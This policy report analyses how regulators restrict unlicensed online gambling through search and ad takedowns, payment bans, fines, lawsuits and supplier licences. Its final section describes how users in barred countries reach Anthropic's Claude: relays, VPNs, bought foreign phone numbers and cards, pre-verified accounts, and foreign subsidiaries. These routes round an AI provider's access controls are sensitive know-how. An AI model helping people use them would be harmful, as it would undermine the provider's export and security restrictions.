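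The social media figures mostly concern illegal lotteries, which people often run through Facebook posts, rather than casinos. All the referrals in April to June 2025 were for illegal lotteries. The Commission reported more than 438 suspected illegal lotteries in 2025, according to Lottery Daily's *Gambling Commission concerned with illegal lotteries presence across social media* (2026). It referred 350 addresses to platforms in the last nine months of that year, so lotteries could account for nearly all of them. This may be why the use of 57 sites fell by only 8% after Facebook removals. If many of those sites were lotteries, we can learn little from that figure about casino advertisements.

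In his January 2026 speech, Miller said that many of the casino advertisements shown to British users on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, promoted sites as outside Gamstop. Meta said it removed such advertisements when someone reported them. Miller replied that Meta could find them itself, since anyone could do so with a keyword search of its public advertising library. He said Meta had suggested that the Commission use AI tools to look for and report them.

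Meta is better able than the Gambling Commission to prevent these advertisements, because it can check them before they run. The Commission can act only once an advertisement is running, when some excluded people may already have clicked on it. The Commission says that Meta committed, soon after the speech, to working further with it on these advertisements. Neither has published figures showing whether fewer of them now appear.

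### Whether this helps people who act on impulse

Like blocking a site, removing search results should help excluded people most when they want to gamble immediately and don't yet have an unlicensed account. Harriet clicked on the first links she saw. If they had led nowhere, the urge might have passed, and she might never have given her contact details to the companies that kept writing to her.

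Removing search results works only if almost no unlicensed sites remain. If a search engine removes three-quarters of them, the others move up the page, and a player needs only one. At the end of September 2026, search engines still listed 496 of the 1,835 sites referred to them that quarter. Removing the last few sites that appear for the most common searches would probably protect more people than removing thousands of pages further down the results.

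Removing advertisements probably does more for each person it reaches than removing search results. Someone who searches for a gambling site already wants to gamble, so a missing result can only delay them. An advertisement can create the urge in someone who was thinking about something else, and participants in Yonder's groups said this had happened to them. The Commission has achieved least on advertising, with 19 removals by affiliates and advertisers in its most recent quarter.

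Removing search results and advertising does little for people who already have an account with an unlicensed site. They may also keep receiving emails and phone calls, and the Commission publishes no enforcement figures for these.

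## Stopping payments to unlicensed sites

People who already have an account with an unlicensed site don't need a search engine or an advertisement to find it, but they still have to deposit money to play. Most deposits start at a bank or payment company in the player's own country, which the government can regulate even when it can't regulate the casino. The Gambling Commission lists payment processing among the core things an illegal operator needs to work at scale.

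### How a bank recognises a gambling deposit

Suppose a woman in Leeds enters her debit card number on a betting site to deposit £50. The site passes the request to its acquiring bank, which processes card payments for merchants. The acquiring bank sends it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the woman her card. The request carries the merchant's name, its country and a four-digit code for its line of business, which is 7995 for gambling. The issuing bank approves or refuses the payment.

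All three companies can stop the deposit. The issuing bank can refuse every payment with the gambling code, or only payments to particular merchants. The acquiring bank can decline to serve the merchant, which stops deposits from every card at once. The network can force the acquiring bank to drop the merchant.

An issuing bank can't tell from the merchant category code whether a site has a licence, because a licensed bookmaker and an offshore casino should both carry 7995. This matters little in Norway, where only two companies are licensed and a bank can refuse payments with that code to everyone else. A British bank would have to check each merchant against a long list of licence holders. The acquiring bank is better placed to know, since it signs the contract with the merchant and assigns the code, but it also earns fees from the merchant's payments.

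### How operators disguise payments

Operators respond by disguising deposits. Some payments reach the issuing bank under the name and code of a non-gambling business. Others go to an intermediary company that collects players' money and passes it on. If a player pays from an e-wallet, which is an account at a payment company, his bank sees only the transfer into the wallet. If he pays in cryptocurrency, the bank sees at most a payment to the exchange where he bought the coins.

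The Commission's bank-data study, which Tupikova reported, found payments to illegal operators, so some of these payments still carry a recognisable name. The study can't show how many others were disguised, and banks would miss those too.

### Norway's payment ban

Norway has banned payments to and from foreign gambling companies since 1 June 2010 to limit access to gambling without a Norwegian licence, according to a report on bank compliance by the country's gambling regulator (Lotteritilsynet, 2024). The law treated companies that processed these payments as accessories to unlawful gambling, according to Gambling Update's *Norway online gambling payments ban signed into law* (2010).

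During the consultation on the ban, the Remote Gambling Association, an industry lobby group, predicted that the ban would fail as long as players wanted games that licensed companies did not offer. It also warned that some payment methods would not give banks the information they needed to comply. The association had an interest in defeating the proposal, but it was right that this second problem was a weakness.

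Norwegian banks must stop payments that they *know* are deposits to or payouts from unlicensed gambling, including payments through intermediaries. Finansklagenemnda, a Norwegian complaints board for financial customers, quoted this rule in a dispute over one customer's payments. The majority of the board found that none of the payments had gone to merchants that had the gambling code or that the regulator had ordered banks to refuse. A bank that relies on the code and the regulator's orders will miss every intermediary that uses another code until the regulator names it.

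Lotteritilsynet therefore issues orders against particular intermediaries. These orders have to specify account numbers, which makes them slow and easy to evade, according to *The Fight Against Illegal Online Gambling* by IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators. Lotteritilsynet's 2021 order to refuse payments to and from foreign gambling, *Vedtak med pålegg om å avvise betalingstransaksjoner til og fra utenlandske pengespill*, covered five payment businesses that all belonged to one company. The regulator had announced the order in September 2020, about 11 months before issuing it.

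The regulator now works faster, but the list of accounts to block can grow while it works. In May 2026, it warned that it would block two accounts belonging to one intermediary. Within about three weeks, tips had brought the total to five, and Lotteritilsynet's order of August 2026 covered them all. The additional accounts may have already existed, so the case doesn't prove that the intermediary opened new ones in response. According to Lotteritilsynet's order of March 2026, several banks reported another intermediary for carrying gambling payments after the regulator had blocked its account numbers in September 2023.

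Broader orders risk stopping legitimate payments. Before issuing its January 2024 order, Lotteritilsynet learned that one account on its draft list was an internal account that a large Norwegian bank used to settle European transfers, not the intermediary's account. Blocking it could have stopped payments unrelated to gambling. In June 2025, the regulator ordered banks to refuse gambling payments to and from an entire payment company. Lotteritilsynet's *Omgjøring av vedtak med pålegg om å avvise betalingstransaksjoner* (2025) changed that order 18 days later.

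In 2017 a complainant told the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Norway follows European market rules, that the way Norway enforced the ban broke European law on payment services. The authority closed the case.

Eight in ten Norwegian banks had routines for contacting customers about payments to or from illegal operators, up from six in ten in 2020, according to Fletcher in *Norway reports rise in bank warnings over illegal operator transactions*. Banks usually let a payment through before contacting the customer about it, so this figure also shows that deposits still arrive. *Informasjonsbrev til norske banker* (2024), a letter to banks from the regulator, Lotteritilsynet, about the same kind of survey, reports that 37% of banks named the regulator's orders as the most effective way to stop players' deposits. The only measures that had not become more common since 2020 were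 checking payments for signs of risk and sharing information with other banks, which are the most likely to uncover a disguised account before the regulator does.

### What happened to offshore gambling in Norway

The workarounds appeared early. A customer asked Finansklagenemnda for compensation for gambling losses paid by credit card in 2014, four years after the ban began. The board rejected such claims after three years, so the case did not test whether the lender should have stopped the payments. Affiverse's *Norway* (2019) reports that by December 2019 Norwegians were still spending about 6 billion kroner with unlicensed companies, which got past the banks by masking payments. Norway tightened its rules from January 2020.

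According to Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?*, the regulator estimated that unlicensed operators' revenue fell by 18% to 1.3 billion kroner in 2024, and that their share of online casino-style games fell from 35% to between 22% and 28%. The regulator credited its combined action against websites, payment companies and advertising.

Website blocking probably contributed little to that fall, because internet providers only began blocking sites in 2025 (Langseth and Klevmo, *Gambling law update*). The remaining possible causes are payment controls, advertising limits and the appeal of the state gambling company, whose player numbers rose by 11% that year. The payment ban was 14 years old by then, so if payment controls helped, the account-specific orders of 2023 and later are a more likely cause than the ban.

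The 2019 and 2024 figures don't show whether the unlicensed market shrank or grew. If the 6 billion kroner for 2019 were losses, the market shrank by 78% in five years. If they were stakes, and players won back 90% of them, losses in 2019 were only 600 million, and the market more than doubled. Parameter, a less reliable source, reports that foreign sites took about 1.9 billion kroner from Norwegians in 2025. If that figure is comparable with the regulator's 1.3 billion for 2024, offshore gambling grew by 46% in the year that website blocking started.

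About 250,000 Norwegians use offshore gambling sites, according to IAGR, so the payment ban has not closed the market. The ban may have made it smaller, but no estimate isolates the ban's effect.

### The American law of 2006

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets. It also required the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for banks and payment companies. Those rules became binding on 1 June 2010, the day Norway's ban began.

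Many American card issuers had been refusing payments marked with the gambling code since the early 2000s, which had pushed players towards e-wallets before the law was passed.

The law had its clearest effect well before banks had to act. Within days of its passage in October 2006, large gambling companies listed on the London stock exchange closed their sites to Americans, and the biggest of them lost more than half its market value in a day. They left because the law exposed them and their directors to prosecution, and they had shareholders, assets and licences to protect.

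Some privately owned poker companies stayed and took over many of the players. In April 2011, federal prosecutors in New York charged 11 people connected with three of these companies, including people who had processed their payments. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had disguised deposits as purchases from invented online shops and, when banks began to notice, had persuaded a few small, struggling banks to process the payments in return for investment. The companies stopped taking deposits from Americans, and some of the defendants later pleaded guilty.

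Company announcements and court records are good evidence of which operators left and how the others moved money, but they contain little about how many people stopped gambling. Other offshore operators kept accepting American players. The two waves of departures suggest that operators responded more to the threat of prosecution than to refused card payments.

### Britain's notices and referrals

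Britain has relied mainly on cooperation from payment companies. In 2014, Mastercard, Visa and PayPal agreed with the Gambling Commission to block payments to unlicensed operators, according to The Paypers. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, later found that nine illegal sites aimed at British players offered Mastercard and two offered Visa (PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Visa Pledge Vigilance Following Gambling Investigation*). The Commission had already received complaints about at least five of the nine. Mastercard replied that it had no direct relationship with the sites, and that acquiring banks were responsible for checking their merchants.

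Since January 2025 the Gambling Commission has been able to report unlicensed sites to Visa. Its staff deposit money on a site with a Visa card and send Visa the transaction details. Visa traces the payment to the acquiring bank and opens a compliance case against that bank. The Commission understands that the bank must then stop serving the merchant, and that the site can no longer take Visa payments.

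The Commission has to make a successful deposit on a site before referring it to Visa, because Visa can't act on a web address alone. This is harder when the site checks customers' identity or payment details (Gambling Commission). By October 2025 the Commission had referred four sites to Visa and had counted about 1,000 unlicensed sites with British visitors. It planned a similar arrangement with Mastercard, and later with e-wallet providers. A site that loses one acquiring bank can look for another.

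The Commission's quarterly counts show even less activity. From April 2025 to March 2026, it sent three cease-and-desist notices to payment companies and recorded two cases in which a company withdrew or disrupted its service, all between July and September 2025. From April to September 2026, it recorded no notices to payment companies and no disruptions, although it sent operators 763 notices (Gambling Commission).

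These rows may understate the work on payments, because referrals to Visa are not notices and the Gambling Commission doesn't say where it counts them. In early 2026, the Commission refused a request for the number of its contacts with each kind of company from 2023 to 2025, arguing that the details would reveal its methods. An internal review upheld the refusal, even for totals. The Commission has published estimates of how far visits fall after geo-blocks, suspensions and search removals, but not after payment disruptions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether two payment disruptions achieved more than two suspended domains would have.

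### The Illegal Gambling Taskforce

The British government set up the Illegal Gambling Taskforce in January 2026 to bring together regulators, police, technology companies and payment companies. Its members include Visa and Mastercard (Fung, *Illegal Gambling Taskforce*, 2026). The first of the three tasks in its terms of reference (*Illegal Gambling Taskforce*, 2026) is to reduce payments to and from illegal operators, and the other two concern online advertising and cooperation between agencies.

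The Taskforce's terms commit its members to solutions that need no new law, and they do not let the Taskforce direct the Commission's operations. Payment companies can therefore agree to do more, but the Taskforce can't make them liable if they don't.

In February the gambling minister, Fiona Twycross, expected tangible results "as early as later this year" (SBC News (2026)). By early November the full Taskforce had met twice and a third meeting was planned before the end of the year. Its sub-groups had met more often. The government had reported "good progress" and mentioned work on paid social media advertisements, but Fung's timeline includes no result on payments. The Taskforce's first term ends in January 2027, after which the government is due to publish findings and recommendations.

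The Commission has said that it will pursue illegal operators' money and assets as well as their websites, according to *Gambling Commission Widens Illegal Market Fight to Payments* (Tupikova, 2026). *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026) reports that the Commission had referred more than £40 million in suspected criminal funds for asset freezing since January. A referral does not mean the money has been frozen, and freezing an operator's money is different from refusing a player's deposit.

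### Deposits by cryptocurrency and credit card

Licensed British operators are not allowed to accept cryptocurrency or credit cards, so a player who pays with either is probably using an unlicensed site. Yonder asked about both payment methods in its December 2024 survey (Gambling Commission).

| Deposit method | In the past four weeks | Earlier in the past year | Longer ago | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
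| Cryptocurrency | 2% | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| Credit card | 6% | 8% | 9% | 23% |

The Commission treats cryptocurrency deposits as a strong sign of illegal gambling, but not a near-certain one, because some people may have confused gambling with trading. One respondent named a cryptocurrency trading site.

The Commission treats credit card deposits as a weaker sign that someone has used an unlicensed site. Some of the older deposits were legal, because the ban on gambling with credit cards began in April 2020. That doesn't explain why 14% said they had used a credit card in the past year, twice the 7% who said they had knowingly used an unlicensed site in that time. The Commission suspects that many confused credit cards with debit cards, and cites a finding that a fifth of British people don't know the difference. Others may have used an unlicensed site without realising it. The 14% and 7%, like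 Yonder's other figures, are shares of recent online gamblers, not of all gamblers.

Credit cards matter even if the 23% is far too high, because they let people lose money they don't have. One self-excluded person in the Commission's earlier interviews had borrowed on them to keep gambling. In Norway, players can use credit cards on unlicensed sites through intermediaries and quickly run up debts of thousands of euros, according to IAGR.

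Cryptocurrency also attracts people to unlicensed sites, and is one of the two biggest search terms that lead them there (Menmuir, 2026). The Commission is exploring whether licensed operators could accept it, but its policy director said in a speech, *Clarion Payment Providers Summit*, that the work was at an early stage (Angus, 2026). Allowing this could bring back players who went offshore only to pay with cryptocurrency, but it would not help self-excluded people.

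### Blocks that bank customers switch on themselves

Many British banks let customers block gambling payments, and often make them wait before lifting the block. The bank refuses payments coded as gambling, whether or not the merchant has a licence, so the block also covers card payments in betting shops, which Gamstop does not cover. It is least effective against unlicensed sites that disguise their payments, which are the sites an excluded person is most likely to use.

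In Yonder's survey, 6% of recent illegal-site users (about seven people) put avoiding bank blocks among their three main reasons for choosing a site, compared with 3% of all respondents. The blocks had presumably stopped these users from gambling at licensed sites and led them to illegal ones. But Yonder didn't ask how much anyone gambled before and after switching on a block, and it left out anyone who had stopped gambling altogether because of one.

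A bank that talks to its customers can do more than block payments by merchant code. Finansklagenemnda's *FinKN 2026-649* (2026) describes a Norwegian bank that noticed possible gambling payments soon after a customer joined in 2021. The customer did not answer the bank's questions, but told it about a gambling problem that autumn. The bank refinanced the customer's debts and gave the customer's brother control of the account. About a year later the brother lost that control, and the customer eventually claimed compensation for gambling payments made through third-party companies. A relative who controls the account can question a payment however it is labelled, but only while the arrangement lasts.

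### When payment controls work

The share of offshore deposits that a payment ban prevents depends on three things:

share of deposits prevented = share that banks can recognise × share of those that banks refuse × share of refused players who don't pay another way

In an invented example, banks recognise half of offshore deposits and refuse 90% of those, and 40% of the refused players give up. The ban then prevents 18% of deposits. Perfect bank compliance would raise this only to 20%, while recognising 90% of deposits, at the original refusal rate, would raise it to 32%. The example shows why Norway's regulator gains little from stricter bank compliance while intermediaries keep appearing under other labels.

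The acquiring bank can do most to improve the labels because it knows its merchants, while the issuing bank has to guess from a name and a code. A rule works best when the acquiring bank loses money or faces prosecution for carrying disguised payments. Norway's duty applies to banks and payment companies that serve Norwegian customers, but many of the companies that collect the money are abroad. A card network can reach acquiring banks in other countries through its own rules, which makes Visa's scheme more promising than its four referrals suggest. The scheme needs far more test purchases, or a duty on the network to look for merchants that disguise payments itself.

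The effect of blocking card payments depends on how many other ways there are to pay. Two networks carry most card payments, so a regulator can put pressure on both. It would have to deal with each e-wallet and intermediary separately, and a cryptocurrency transfer has no merchant code that a bank could use to block it. As card payments are blocked, determined players will move to methods that are harder to control. But someone who wants to gamble immediately and has only a debit card must first open a wallet or buy cryptocurrency, which delays them much as a blocked website would.

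## Taking action against operators, suppliers and their home regulators

Blocking websites, search results and payments makes an unlicensed site harder to use but leaves the company behind it in business. Regulators can also act against that company, the studios that supply its games, or the government that licenses it. Success depends mostly on whether the target has something to lose in the restricting country, such as money, a licence or the prospect of one.

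An operator gains by staying in a country illegally as long as:

profit from the country's players > value of what the country can take × chance that it succeeds in taking it

In an invented example, an operator earns €2 million a year from Swedish players and faces a €5 million fine. If the state has a 60% chance of collecting, the expected cost is €3 million, so leaving the Swedish market is cheaper. At 1%, the expected cost is €50,000, and even a fine ten times larger would cost only €500,000 on average. Raising fines therefore does little where the state can rarely collect them.

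### Why fines on offshore operators often go unpaid

An offshore operator usually has no office or bank account in the country that fines it, so the regulator needs help from the authorities where the company is based. The Swedish Gambling Authority wrote in March 2025 that such help from countries outside the EU and its close trading partners was "practically non-existent".

Collecting fines is difficult even inside the EU. The Brussels I bis regulation requires courts in one member state to enforce civil and commercial judgments from another, but it excludes administrative matters, which usually include a regulator's fines. A gambler who wins a refund from a Maltese company in a Vienna court can therefore, in principle, enforce it in Malta more easily than the Austrian state can enforce a fine against the same company.

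Some operators licensed outside the EU use payment agents inside it. In December 2024, the Swedish regulator found that about half of the companies whose sites it monitors had such an agent, nearly always in Cyprus. The agent gives the operator access to European payment systems, but European authorities can inspect it.

There is little evidence that fines deter operators. Gainsbury, Abarbanel and Blaszczynski (*Factors Influencing Internet Gamblers' Use of Offshore Online Gambling Sites*, 2019) found relatively limited support for threats of fines and the other usual measures, but noted that researchers had not examined any of them closely. A regulator that announces large fines should also publish how much it has collected.

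### Players who sue for their losses

Players in Austria and Germany have sued operators without a local licence to get their money back. They argue that the law barred the operator from offering the game, so the contract is void and the operator must return the players' lost stakes. Litigation funders often pay for these suits in return for a share of the refund.

In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that EU law allows a country to ban games that another member state has licensed, and to let players reclaim their losses (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23*, 2026). A player in Germany had lost money between June 2019 and July 2021 on virtual slot machines and bets on lottery draws offered by two companies with Maltese licences. German law banned both products at the time. The player assigned his claims to a company, which sued in Malta, and the Maltese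 court asked the CJEU about EU law. The CJEU held that a country may treat the contracts as void even if it later legalises the games, as Germany did in July 2021.

Lawsuits can drive a company out of a market if it has money and a reputation to protect. They led one operator to leave Austria in 2021, according to Focus Gaming News' *Bill to liberalise Austrian gambling market reportedly ready for debate*. Lawsuits are a much weaker threat to a company in Curaçao, because Brussels I bis doesn't oblige courts there to enforce an Austrian judgment.

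Refunds may also encourage some people to gamble offshore. A player who bets €100 with an even chance of winning €90 loses €5 on average. If he has a one-in-five chance of recovering a lost stake, he gains €5 on average, before legal costs. The CJEU held that taking part in such games isn't enough to prove an abuse of rights under EU law, and left questions of bad faith to national law. A refund can make up some of the losses of a self-excluded person who gambled on impulse, but it may arrive years later.

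### Malta's law against foreign judgments

Most of these claims are against companies licensed in Malta, whose government describes the industry as essential to the economy. In June 2023, Malta added Article 56A to its Gaming Act, an amendment widely known as Bill 55. The article requires Maltese courts to refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against a Maltese licensee if the judgment is based on the company's services being illegal in another member state and those services were legal under Maltese law. It also bars some legal actions in Malta against licensees.

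Maltese courts have applied Article 56A. In one case, reported by the Maltese business services firm CSB Group, an Austrian court had ordered an operator to refund about €488,000 to a player. The Maltese court endorsed the article, so the player could not collect the money in Malta. On 30 January 2026, another Maltese judge refused to enforce a 2022 refund judgment from Vienna, according to Muscat Mizzi's *Maltese Court refuses recognition of Austrian gambling judgment*.

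Malta justifies the law by arguing that EU companies are free to provide services across borders, and that judgments which ignore this freedom conflict with Maltese public policy. Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, rejected this in April 2026. He considered the law "manifestly incompatible" with the EU's rules on judgments (CJEU, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24*, 2026). A Maltese gambling licence is valid only in Malta and in countries that choose to recognise it. A court can't refuse a foreign judgment just because it thinks the other court misapplied EU law, or because of the cost to a national industry.

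The CJEU did not rule on whether Malta's Bill 55 is compatible with EU law. A lawyer had advised an Austrian litigation funder that Maltese courts could not possibly apply the new law. The funder kept paying for lawsuits, and a few weeks later a Maltese court applied it. The Austrian court had to decide whether the lawyer had been careless, which depended on what a reasonable lawyer would have thought at the time, not on whether the law was valid. The CJEU therefore declared the Austrian court's questions inadmissible on 19 November 2026 (Goldsmith, 2026, *ECJ sidesteps ruling on compatibility of Malta's Bill 55 with EU law*).

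Article 56A therefore remains in force, though the Advocate General's reasoning suggests that Malta would probably lose if a suitable case reached the court. The European Commission could bring one. It opened infringement proceedings against Malta in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *CJEU rules on European Account Preservation Orders in cross-border gambling dispute*, and these can end in financial penalties. For now, Article 56A protects the companies when players try to collect.

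### Bank accounts and directors outside Malta

Article 56A binds only Maltese courts, so creditors have looked for operators' money in other countries. One Austrian judgment against a Maltese operator became final in April 2022, but the operator did not pay. The player applied for a European Account Preservation Order, which freezes a debtor's bank accounts in other EU countries. The first court refused because the judgment was already old and nothing seemed urgent. In May 2026, on a question from an appeal court, the CJEU ruled that a court assessing urgency may consider what the debtor did years earlier and whether the debtor's home country has a law that could hinder enforcement (CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-198/24* (2026)). Article 56A can therefore support a player's application to freeze an operator's accounts outside Malta.

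Players have also sued directors personally. An Austrian customer of a Maltese company in liquidation sued its two directors, and the CJEU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-77/24* (2026) that players in such cases can generally rely on the law of the country where they live. Austrian courts had suspended almost all similar suits while they waited for this ruling, according to DLA Piper's *CJEU clarifies applicable law for director liability in cross-border online gambling case*. Players still have to prove that the directors are liable. Malta's regulator called the ruling "definitely impactful" but "neither groundbreaking nor unexpected", as Malta Business Weekly's *Gaming industry under growing EU pressure* reports.

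Claims against directors personally matter because an operator can escape debts by closing one company and opening another, but a director can't do that with debts he owes himself. A director who owns a home or wants to work elsewhere in the EU has something to lose even when the company has no assets.

### Austria's conditions for a licence

Austria is trying to give operators a reason to pay the taxes and player refunds they owe. Its draft gambling law of June 2026 would replace a monopoly on online casino games with an unlimited number of licences, and would create a central exclusion register. A company that had served Austrians without a licence could apply only if it had paid its overdue gambling taxes and every final refund judgment players had won against it. Its home country would also have to enforce Austrian judgments, according to DLA Piper's *Austria’s Online Gambling Reform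 Takes Shape* (2026). Companies based in Malta would struggle to meet this condition as long as Maltese courts apply Article 56A.

The law firm Freshfields notes that the conditions cover the whole corporate group and each brand. An operator could not leave its debts in one company and apply through another.

The draft also requires operators to stop unlicensed business in Austria by 1 January 2027 and stay out until they have a licence. Those who leave later must wait 18 months, and those still operating after 2029 must wait two years.

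These conditions would affect operators very differently. Suppose a company owes €15 million in refunds and taxes and expects a profit of €5 million a year over a five-year licence. Paying €15 million to make €25 million makes sense, and missing the deadline would cost the company 18 months of profit, or €7.5 million. A company with the same debts that expects only €1 million a year would do better to stay unlicensed, and a long wait would not deter a company that never intends to apply. Focus Gaming News reports that legal experts have warned the cost could be too high for smaller operators.

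Licences have attracted operators before. Gainsbury and colleagues cite an estimate that the offshore share of French online gambling fell from 65% in 2009 to 20% in 2011, after a reform let previously illegal operators operate legally. As in Sweden, part of that fall probably came from operators getting licences and keeping the same customers. That still helps people on an exclusion register, because newly licensed companies have to check it.

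Malta has delayed the Austrian law by formally objecting to it. EU countries must notify each other of certain draft rules, and a formal objection extends the waiting period before a country can adopt them. Tupikova (2026), in *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December*, reports that Austria can't adopt the law before 7 December 2026 and must explain how it will respond to Malta's objection.

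### Curaçao and the next haven

In Sweden, operators licensed outside the EU are a larger part of the problem than those licensed in Malta. According to the Swedish Gambling Authority, 38% of Swedish traffic to unlicensed gambling sites in 2024 went to sites claiming a licence from Curaçao, a Caribbean island within the Kingdom of the Netherlands. Excluding skin-betting sites, which generally have no licence anywhere, the share was about two-thirds.

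For decades, Curaçao's government gave master licences to a handful of private companies, which sold sublicences to other operators. One sublicence covered every kind of online gambling, and the government had little direct supervision over the holders. During the pandemic, Curaçao needed financial support from the Netherlands, which made gambling reform a condition of it. Under a new law that took effect in December 2024, operators must get their licences directly from the island's gambling authority. Sweden has no influence over Curaçao comparable to that of the Netherlands.

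Curaçao's reform could fail to help excluded players even if every operator complied. In a Swedish survey from November 2024, the main reason people gave for avoiding unlicensed sites was the risk of not being paid their winnings. Stricter supervision may reduce that risk and make the sites more attractive. To protect people on Spelpaus, a foreign regulator has to make its licensees refuse players from countries where they have no licence. Gainsbury and colleagues found that some licensing authorities require this.

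Operators who dislike the new rules can also move to another jurisdiction. Anjouan, an island in the Comoros off East Africa, has lower requirements than Curaçao and issues licences quickly, according to the Swedish regulator. Its licensees received 5% of unlicensed traffic from Sweden in 2024, the last year of Curaçao's old system. To judge the reform, regulators should track the combined share of all such jurisdictions, which was about 45% that year. If Curaçao's share fell to 20% while Anjouan's rose to 23%, operators would have moved and excluded players would be no better protected.

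### Which unlicensed sites Swedish law covers

A regulator can act only against operators that are breaking its law. At the time of the Swedish Gambling Authority's March 2025 report, Sweden's Gambling Act covered an online site only if it was aimed at Sweden, so the regulator could not act against about two-thirds of unlicensed gambling. Swedish text and kronor counted as aiming at Sweden, even on a tiny site, but a site in English that took euros from thousands of Swedes could be legal.

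This condition also weakened the duty to refuse card payments and the ban on promoting illegal gambling, because both depend on whether a site needs a Swedish licence. Police, prosecutors and payment companies had to judge whether a site needed one too, often without specialist knowledge.

In January 2025, the Swedish government appointed an investigator to suggest how to clarify and widen the law. The investigator proposed in September 2025 that the law should apply if people in Sweden can take part in the gambling, even if the site is not aimed at them.

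A test of this kind would make most unlicensed gambling illegal even if the sites changed nothing. It wouldn't make fines easier to collect in Anjouan, but it could influence companies licensed in other EU countries. These companies usually market themselves in English and avoid kronor, which suggests that they want to stay within the law. If the law changed, some would probably geo-block Sweden or apply for a Swedish licence. The CJEU's ruling on the German ban also makes it harder for them to argue that a Maltese licence is enough.

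### Game suppliers with licences to lose

Most online casinos rent their games from studios, usually through a platform company that connects a casino to many studios. The game typically runs on the studio's servers, so the studio can refuse players from a particular country even when the casino accepts them.

Many studios also sell to licensed casinos, so regulators can threaten that income. Licensed sites hold 72% to 82% of Sweden's online casino market. A studio whose Swedish income was split in the same proportion would earn between 2.6 and 4.6 times as much from licensed gambling as from unlicensed. If it believed the regulator would act, it would be foolish to risk its licensed income to keep its unlicensed income.

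Sweden has required a permit for gambling software since 1 July 2023, and about 190 suppliers had one by March 2025. Permit holders may not supply operators that need a Swedish licence but lack one. The Swedish Gambling Authority judges that the permit requirement has made illegal sites less attractive. But after sending every permit holder an information letter and inspecting some of them, it still found permit holders' games on sites without the necessary licence. In January 2025 it called all permit holders to meetings and warned that it might begin strict supervision.

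The suppliers blamed the unclear boundary between unlicensed and illegal gambling. This was a reasonable explanation, since a studio could lawfully supply a site that wasn't aimed at Sweden even if Swedes played there. The regulator accepted it, but only as part of the problem. Until January 2025 the regulator had mostly relied on information and inspections, so some suppliers may have thought they were unlikely to lose their permits.

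Britain has used the threat of losing a licence more directly. In December 2024, the Gambling Commission began reviewing the licence of a large live-casino supplier after finding its games on unlicensed sites open to British players. The company tightened its controls on which sites could offer its games in regulated European countries, and said this had reduced its European revenue in early 2025. The loss suggests that the games did disappear from some sites, although players there may have switched to other games. A casino that loses one supplier can rent games from another that has no licences to protect, so the measure works best on popular games that are hard to replace.

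### Prosecutions in Britain

Prosecution can lead to prison for individuals as well as fines for companies, but Britain rarely uses it. The Gambling Commission recorded one prosecution between April 2025 and September 2026, in the last quarter of 2025, and its table gives no details of the defendant. In the same period, the Commission sent operators 1,257 cease-and-desist notices, so there was less than one prosecution per 1,000 notices. Some operators received several notices, so the rate per operator was somewhat higher, but still very low.

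The Commission may be moving towards more prosecutions. It began six criminal investigations in those 18 months, four of them between July and September 2026. It made 165 referrals to other agencies, regulators or police, 111 of them in that last quarter. Investigations take time, so any rise in prosecutions would appear later.

Even a large increase would mainly affect people British courts can reach, such as a director who lives in Britain or someone running an illegal lottery from home. The American prosecutions of 2011 went further because they included people who processed payments through American banks.

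### What each target can lose

The table compares the possible targets by what they have to lose in the restricting country, or in other countries that enforce its judgments.

| Target | What it can lose | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator licensed in Curaçao or Anjouan | Little besides its players there | Weak; fines are hard to collect |
| Operator licensed in another EU country | Bank accounts in the EU, and its reputation | Moderate; Malta's law protects money held in Malta |
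| Operator that wants a local licence | Years of licensed profit | Strong if the expected profit exceeds its debts |
| Director | Personal savings and property | Possibly strong, but few cases have tested it |
| Game supplier with a local licence | Its income from licensed casinos | Strong if the regulator is ready to withdraw the licence |
| Home government | Financial support, or EU penalties | Depends on its ties to the restricting country |

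Unlike operators and suppliers, players nearly always have something to lose in the restricting country, and some countries make it an offence to take part in illegal gambling. This may deter people who were only looking for better odds. For people on an exclusion register, it adds a criminal penalty to their gambling losses and may discourage them from telling a bank, clinic or helpline that they have started gambling again.

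## How users in barred countries reach restricted AI models

Anthropic does not sell Claude, its family of AI models, to people or companies in China. Many use it anyway, often through a relay. A relay is a server that passes many users' requests to an AI provider through accounts the relay's operator controls, so Anthropic sees the relay but not its users.

Anthropic has published more about this than other providers, but others are affected too. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions, according to the law and policy website Just Security.

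### Location, phone and card checks

As basic checks on where customers are, Anthropic geo-blocks China and requires new customers to supply a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian based parts of this account on informal conversations with people in the market.

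Geo-blocking stops only people without a VPN, and many Chinese developers already use one to get past their own government's internet controls. A VPN can't meet the phone and card requirements, which call for a link to a phone company and a bank in another country. Some specialists now sell foreign phone numbers for the sign-up check, others arrange overseas card payments, and account merchants sell accounts that have already passed every check.

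Each account has to pass these checks only once, however many people then use it. The checks are therefore more of an inconvenience to individuals who want one account for themselves than to businesses that open accounts in bulk.

### The ownership rule and how companies get round it

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore has a genuine Singapore address, phone number and bank account, so it passes all of these checks. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) that barred firms were using foreign subsidiaries in this way, and gave this as the reason for its rule against companies controlled by owners in barred countries.

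Anthropic's rule covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a barred country. A German firm owned by the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore barred. A firm in which the Beijing company holds only 40% passes the 50% test, but Anthropic can still refuse it if its ownership structure puts it under Chinese control. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to develop competing models.

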